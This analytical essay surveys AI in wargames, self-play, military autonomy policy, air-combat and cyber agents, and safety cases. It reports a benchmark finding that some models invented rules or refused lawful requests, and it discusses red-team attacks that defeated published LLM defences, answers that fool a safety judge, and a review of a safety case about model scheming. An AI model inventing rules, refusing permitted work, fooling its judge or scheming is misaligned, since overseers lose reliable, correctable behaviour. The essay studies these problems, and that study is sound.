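*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) makes the reward for escalation explicit, using a game in which a nuclear launch always wins and the opponent can't retaliate. Several of the nine models tested launched almost every time. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. With an English prompt, its launch rate was 93% when it was instructed to reason in English and 37% when it was instructed to reason in Japanese. The payoffs were identical, so the difference probably came from something the model had learned from its training texts.

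Panda and Reddie, who also reject machine wargames as evidence about human decisions, attribute the escalation to the texts the models were trained on. Writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and much less about how to back down or accept defeat. States also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely appear in the training data. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training otherwise similar models on different texts.

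League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest that the game's objectives may matter more. In their border crisis between two nuclear powers, the players set their own goals and described their moves freely. The two sides found ways out of the crisis, even after one of them, Red, received additional tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began only when the designers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran only a few games of each version. They also acknowledge that they changed both the goals and the format of the moves from Payne's design, so they can't tell which change mattered.

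| Study | How players choose | What decides the outcome | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 27 listed actions | Fixed effects of each action, plus a language model's summary | 0 to 0.21% of actions by safety-trained models, with no initial attack |
| Payne | 30 listed actions | A formula that favours the side that escalates further | 20 of 21 games |
| Touchent | A scale from 0 to 10 | A launch always wins | 0 to 100% of runs, depending on model, language and scenario |
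| Jensen and colleagues | Five listed options | Nothing, since each question stands alone | Under 2% of answers for every model |
| League and Dawson | Free-form moves | Not described | Only after Red received an explicit objective |

Some of the disagreement in the last column arises because Payne counted games that included nuclear use, while Jensen and colleagues counted individual answers. Payne's games lasted 16 turns on average, or about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, the highest rate that Jensen and colleagues found, about 45% of games would include at least one use. The counting method therefore explains a good part of the difference, but not why Payne's figure is as high as 95%.

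A list of options can also distort the result by leaving out the compromises that end real crises. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of their questions, models chose it in 19% of answers about escalation. They chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, each time proposing conditional cooperation. Free-form moves avoid this problem but give the umpire more power. If a language model decides how a rival reacts to an unusual peace offer, its biases become part of the rules.

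Designers can try to build more realistic limits into a game. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a NATO wargame about the Arctic in which an AI played Russia. The AI had to make a single national decision each turn and weigh strategic objectives against the risk of escalation. Such limits may make the AI a more believable opponent, but they also make its behaviour depend even more on the designers' view of Russia.

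### Language models trained by self-play

Training a language model by self-play could improve its judgement in a crisis, but only if the games reward the right behaviour. GameSmith's games are all zero-sum, so a model trained on them is never rewarded for finding a settlement that suits both sides. Meta's Cicero, which reached human-level play in Diplomacy with negotiation, combined a language model with separate planning. As Rivera and colleagues note, the planning relied on models trained by reinforcement learning, so Cicero's success isn't evidence that a language model can learn diplomacy just by talking to itself.

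Developers also use self-play to make language models safer. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), Mickel Liu, Liwei Jiang and colleagues have one model play both an attacker, which writes prompts meant to produce harmful answers, and a defender, which responds. Another model judges the answers. One role's gain is the other's loss, which makes an equilibrium argument possible:

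1. For every prompt, the defender has at least one answer that the judge counts as safe, such as a refusal. It can therefore secure a perfect safety score.
2. In a zero-sum game, the defender gets at least that score at any equilibrium, so the attacker never succeeds.
3. If some prompt still had a chance of producing an unsafe answer, the attacker could gain by sending it, and the pair wouldn't be at an equilibrium.
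4. So at an equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely.

The argument is valid, but it holds only if training reaches an equilibrium over every possible prompt. As with KataGo, a new attacker may find weaknesses that the training opponents missed. "Safe" also means whatever the judge accepts, so an answer that fools the judge counts as a success for the defender.

A defender that refuses everything would satisfy the theorem but be useless, so developers also reward helpful answers. This can change the best policy. Suppose one in ten people who ask a certain question would misuse the answer, and the defender loses 5 points for helping one of them and 1 point for refusing an honest user. It then loses 0.5 points on average by answering and 0.9 by refusing, so the best policy is to answer, even though this sometimes helps people who misuse the answer.

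At an equilibrium, an attacker should gain nothing by changing its method, so adaptive attacks are the natural test of such a defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences for language models, adapting their methods to each one. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The defence trained by Liu, Jiang and colleagues was not among the 12, so this isn't direct evidence against it, but it too would need testing against attackers that had no part in its training.

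### Testing whether self-play carries over

League and Dawson propose an experiment that would answer part of the question. Using one fixed version of a model and one scenario, it would vary whether players write their own moves or choose from a menu, and whether they set their own goals or the designers assign them. Fifty games of each of the four combinations, 200 in total, would easily distinguish a nuclear-use rate of 95% from one of 50%, but 50 games without any nuclear use would only rule out rates above about 6%.

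To learn about self-play, the experimenters would also have to train some of the players that way. They could take copies of the same model, train each with a different random seed on crisis games that both sides can lose, and keep one untrained copy for comparison. Each copy should then play:

- itself, and copies from other seeds;
- models from other developers;
- human experts;
- a stubborn opponent that always escalates, like the constant darer in chicken.

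If the trained copies did better than the untrained one only when they played themselves, they would probably have learned a private convention, as the Hanabi agents did. If they also did better with strangers, in crises unlike those in training, that would be good evidence that what they learned in self-play carries over. Several umpires, including people, should score the same games independently. If the advantage disappeared under a different umpire, that would suggest that training had fitted the agent to one umpire's habits.

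Nobody can check the payoffs in such games against a real nuclear war. Historical crises offer a partial check, but a model may repeat the history in its training data. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the game. Experimenters would therefore have to change the history step by step to find the point at which the model starts responding to the state of the game.

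## What reliable use in military and cyber conflict requires

Armed forces have to decide which systems to field long before researchers have settled how self-play agents behave against unfamiliar opponents. The rules for those decisions require evidence of how systems perform against enemies who adapt, where the experimental evidence is weakest.

### What the Pentagon requires

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and gave its first major update in January 2023. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, reviewed the update in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023).

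The Department of Defense's revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls for enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that an autonomous weapon will work as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must also finish each engagement within time and area limits that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get an operator's input.

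This demand is weaker than a guaranteed minimum performance against every possible opponent. It requires sufficient confidence rather than proof, and covers only realistic countermeasures, much as a safety filter covers only the disturbances its designers included. Someone therefore has to decide what an enemy could realistically do. Wang and colleagues beat KataGo with an opponent that loses to novices, which a sensible tester might well have left out before their attack.

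The directive accounts for rules that change. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. They must repeat the review if the algorithms, targets, environment or expected enemy countermeasures change beyond what they approved. But a countermeasure that nobody expects can't trigger a review until an enemy has used it.

The armed services must also test any change they make to a weapon after its initial operational tests. An agent that updated its network after every engagement would need new tests after every update, so a weapon probably could not keep learning in the field and still comply.

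The largest exemption from the senior review covers weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people.

Outsiders can't tell how demanding the review is in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report by the Congressional Research Service, which found that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons.

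In July 2026, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed an update because nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The same month, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a first step in Congress, though the panel's approval did not make the rules law.

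### The Red Cross and the UN talks

In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to limit where, for how long and against what targets the rest can be used.

The ICRC's test concerns a weapon's effects, so an agent with unpredictable tactics wouldn't automatically fail it. Suppose an interceptor can fire only at objects flying faster than 200 km/h inside a 5 km circle, and only for ten minutes after an operator switches it on. These limits let anyone work out where it could do harm, even if its manoeuvres are unpredictable. The operator would still have to know that no civilian aircraft was due to cross the circle.

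States have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, under a convention on inhumane weapons. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic lists ten countries that are investing heavily in these weapons and have consistently resisted calls to negotiate binding rules. They include the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the United Kingdom.

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly called for a treaty by 2026. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations. The expert group that meets under the convention was to draft elements of an agreement in time for a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so one state can block a text. A treaty made elsewhere wouldn't bind the military powers that stayed out.

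A treaty that banned unpredictable weapons would need a test of predictability. For a self-play agent, the result could depend on whether inspectors tested it against ordinary opponents or against an opponent trained to beat it.

### Predictable to commanders, unpredictable to the enemy

Both a commander and the enemy want to know what a weapon will do. When the agent's play is random, it's possible to inform the commander without helping the enemy. For example, the patrol in the smuggling game can safely publish its probabilities.

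But this gives the commander only a forecast of averages. The patrol watches the main road three nights in four, so it has a 1 in 64 chance of leaving the road unwatched on any three given nights. A commander who saw this happen could reasonably suspect a fault, and three nights of records wouldn't show whether there was one.

A clever plan is harder to accept than a random one. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, ask whether an officer would risk thousands of lives on a strategy that went against all their training and experience. They begin with Ulysses Grant's stalled campaign against Vicksburg in 1863. Against the advice of his friend William Sherman, Grant marched his army past the city and attacked from the far side without a secure supply line. Vicksburg surrendered that July.

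A machine might propose an equally strange plan and be right. Its commander would have little evidence except its record in other contests, and a brilliant plan and a serious error can look the same. In *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, Scharre (2023) expects militaries to trust an agent with quicker reflexes more readily than one whose long-term plan nobody understands.

Fixed limits help, because a commander can rely on them without foreseeing the agent's tactics. But the enemy can learn and exploit them. If an agent's drones never fly within 20 km of a border, the other side can put its missile launchers there. If a weapon stops whenever it loses contact with its operator, the enemy has a reason to jam the radio link. A state might therefore publish some limits, such as a rule never to fire first, and keep others secret.

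### From simulated dogfights to a real fighter

Air combat has an unusually full public record. In August 2020 DARPA staged the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s against one another using only guns. Heron Systems, a small US company, won with an agent it had trained by deep reinforcement learning over about four billion simulations, against a league of other agents it had built.

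The agent then fought an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot in the simulator and won 5–0. (Scharre gives the score as 15–0, but DARPA reported five dogfights.) The agent relied on gunshots fired while the two aircraft flew head-on towards each other. The Air Force bans this shot in training because the planes could collide. Nobody had programmed the agent to use it, and one fighter pilot called such shots "almost impossible" for humans.

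The ban is a rule of peacetime training, and the simulator didn't enforce it. Whether the tactic is an advantage or a defect depends on how much would be lost in a collision, which is far more with a crewed fighter than with a cheap drone. An agent can therefore beat its opponent, as its designers hoped, and still surprise them with its tactics.

The score is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. Five straight wins show, with 95% confidence, only that the agent would win more than about 55% of such fights against that pilot. Fifteen would raise this figure to about 82%. The simulator also gave the agent its opponent's exact position and speed, which real sensors can't provide, and the pilot had very little time to search for a weakness.

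DARPA and the Air Force moved the work to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly. AI agents first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 they flew it in dogfights against a crewed F-16. The two aircraft passed within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour.

The X-62A had both run-time assurance, the aerospace term for a safety filter, and safety pilots on board who could switch the agent off. DARPA reported in April 2024 that the pilots hadn't needed to do so during the dogfights, but it didn't disclose who won.

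The engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. A flight without problems was therefore partly evidence about software that the team had replaced by the next flight. Limits outside the agent are especially valuable in a programme like this because a proof about them can still hold after the agent changes.

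In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab let Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, fly a Gripen E in fights beyond visual range. One was against a real Gripen, and a safety pilot was again on board. DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme is aimed at longer-range fights between several aircraft, where each side must act on incomplete sensor data.

These flights are good evidence that a learned policy can control a real fighter safely when people and software can overrule it. They are much weaker evidence about war, because the opponents were colleagues who had agreed to the rules beforehand. Public accounts of the flights don't describe anyone training an adversary to beat the finished agent.

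Scharre's account of OpenAI Five, a team of Dota 2 agents, better illustrates what happens when the rules change. The agents won 99.4% of more than 7,000 online games. But whenever the game's developer added characters, items or maps, OpenAI's researchers had to perform what they called "surgery" on the network, because retraining from scratch would have taken too long and cost too much. In one match, OpenAI let the audience choose the agents' characters. The audience chose badly, and the agents stuck to familiar tactics that did not suit those characters.

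OpenAI knew about each update and had time to adapt. An air force would often discover a change by losing aircraft to it.

### Self-play for cyber defence

Hammar and Stadler (2020), in *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*, believed they were the first to apply self-play to network security. Their zero-sum game has four machines: the attacker's own computer, two intermediate machines and a target that holds data. In each round both sides act once:

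1. The attacker either scouts a machine to learn its defences or attacks it. There are four types of attack, and each attempt adds 1 to the attacker's strength in that type.
2. The defender either strengthens one machine against one type of attack or improves its ability to detect intruders.
3. If the attacker's strength exceeds the machine's defence against that type, the attacker takes over the machine and can see its neighbours. If not, the defender detects the attacker with a probability between 0 and 90%, depending on the machine's monitoring.
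4. The attacker wins by taking over the target, and the defender wins by detecting the attacker first.

Even this tiny network has too many possible states to list in a table. Nine numbers from 0 to 9 describe each machine, which makes 10^36 states. Hammar and Stadler therefore used neural networks and trained each side against a pool of earlier opponents. (Their formula gives 10^80 states, because it multiplies the numbers of attack and defence attributes instead of adding them.)

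Their method did better than two alternatives, and the resulting strategies looked like what a sensible human would do. But it was still difficult to get both sides to settle on stable strategies, and if a defender keeps changing during training, its owner has no obvious version to deploy.

The rules of the game also show why a deterministic defence is risky. Suppose a machine has no protection against any of the four types of attack, and the defender has time to strengthen it against only one before the first attack. If the defender always picks the same type, an attacker who knows this can use another and get in every time. If the defender picks one of the four at random, with equal probability, it blocks a quarter of attacks on average, even when the attacker knows the probabilities.

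Many real defences are deterministic. A firewall with fixed rules, for example, treats the same traffic the same way every time, so an attacker can learn what it lets through by probing it repeatedly. Some randomness would make that harder, but a defender can only randomise among the defences it has. A newly discovered software flaw is like a fifth type of attack in Hammar and Stadler's model, and their defender has no action that protects against it.

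Directive 3000.09 excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so its requirement to test against adaptive adversaries doesn't apply in cyber conflict, where adversaries may adapt fastest. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told reporters that other policies govern these capabilities and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive (DefenseScoop, 2023).

Testing a cyber agent can cause real harm if engineers assume the test network is isolated without checking. Suppose they train an attacking agent by self-play and test it on a simulated network that a configuration mistake has connected to the internet. The agent could then break into a real company's systems while doing what it was trained to do.

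A proof about the agent's behaviour in a simulated network doesn't apply if its actions reach a real one. Testers can limit the agent more dependably by running it on hardware with no route to the internet, because that limit would hold whatever the agent concluded about its surroundings.

### Safety cases for wargames

A wargame can do harm by giving leaders bad advice. Matlin and Riedl (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argue that no wargame involving language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. Both also worked on the more optimistic 2025 paper by Matlin and colleagues.

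A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For the interceptor with the 5 km circle, the objective might be a maximum rate of firing at the wrong target. The evidence would include the results of attacks by trained adversaries with a stated budget. The scope would list the sensors, the airspace and the enemy countermeasures for which the argument holds.

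Matlin and Riedl's concern about open-ended wargames is that a model's text can determine both what a player attempts and what then becomes true in the game. They name five failure modes, which might look like this in practice:

- **Decision laundering:** a staff that already favours a plan runs the game, then presents the model's approval as independent analysis.
- **Adjudication opacity:** the model rules that a blockade has failed, and nobody can reconstruct why.
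- **Role collapse:** a model playing a hostile leader slips back into the manner of a helpful assistant.
- **Escalation-through-adjudication:** the umpire model treats an ambiguous manoeuvre as an attack, and the players react to its ruling.
- **Failure of strategic imagination:** no player thinks of the odd compromise or deception that a person might have tried.

Self-play could make the problems with adjudication worse. Training an agent for millions of games under one umpire model reinforces whatever strategies that umpire rewards, whether or not they would work against a real state. Better umpiring would help, and *Thumb on the scale* (2026) proposes improving AI judges by borrowing practices from traditional wargame adjudication.

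Matlin and Riedl do see a use for these games today, as stress tests for models that might influence decisions. If a model launches a nuclear strike for no good reason, the test has exposed a fault. But a game without such a strike isn't a safety case, just as a failed attack on a Go program doesn't show that the program is secure.

*ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark based on military doctrine, found that some models invented rules when asked to justify an action, while others refused lawful requests. The models were better at spotting relevant facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing competing values or judging proportionality. The paper concludes that it is too early to use general-purpose models for military decision support without additional controls.

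The proposal's weak point is the safety case. Critics cited in *Safety cases for frontier AI* warn that safety cases can give false assurance because they are very difficult to write adequately or review properly. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming (secretly working against its developers). They found important gaps, which they attributed to the state of the field rather than to the company.

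A safety case for crisis advice would be even harder to make, since nobody can check the umpire's rulings against a real nuclear war. Taken literally, Matlin and Riedl's standard would therefore rule out almost every consequential use of these games for now. The standard seems right for advice on nuclear escalation, but it may be too strict for games about subjects such as fuel deliveries, where planners can compare the results with real exercises.

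### The case for moving faster

People who want faster adoption point out that doing without these systems also has drawbacks. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that planners can run many more simulations with language models than with people alone. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that models will ever replace expert players, but mentions lower costs and easier repetition as the other side's more moderate arguments. Cohen shares Panda and Reddie's view of what wargames are for, and adds that a model makes a poor stand-in for officials who know less than it does and forget some of what they know.

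For weapons, the argument is mostly about speed. Scharre argues that superhuman reaction times, precision and coordination could be extremely valuable in combat, and that militaries should run more experiments to learn how to use them. US policy has moved firmly in this direction:

- In June 2026, Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported a presidential order covering the armed forces and national security agencies.
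- In July, as Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, describes, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put uncrewed systems under a single manager who reports directly to the top of the department.
- In October Hegseth issued a directive to speed up defences against drones. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, quotes a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force, who said it would not put up with slow bureaucracy while the threat was moving so quickly.
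- In December, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), officials received deadlines for setting up a command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

The argument from speed is quite strong for drone defence. Suppose the current system stops 60 of every 100 drones. A new one stops 80, but only 20 once the enemy has found its weakness. If p is the chance that the enemy has already found it, the new system stops 80 − 60p on average, which is better than the old one when p is below 1/3. The argument is stronger if crews can switch back to the old system as soon as results get worse, and weaker if the enemy saves its discovery for one very large attack.

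Such weapons also fit the directive's exception for supervised defence against incoming equipment. They engage targets often enough to provide data, and some failures are survivable.

Advice in a crisis has few of these advantages. The decisions are rare and may be irreversible, and *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* warns that a model's speed and lack of emotion may become weaknesses in a crisis. Keeping a human in charge helps less than it appears to. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* argues that these systems narrow the choices before a person sees them, and that officers under time pressure can hardly verify their recommendations. It notes that the Pentagon has already moved from experimenting with these systems to using them more widely in operations, most recently in Iran.

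Faster buying would also make buyers' selection criteria more important. Jensen and colleagues, whose benchmark tests models on nuclear decisions, warn that military users could treat it as a procurement guide and choose the models that most often comply or resort to force. They ask readers to treat inconsistency between runs and sensitivity to wording as defects, not as settings to adjust.
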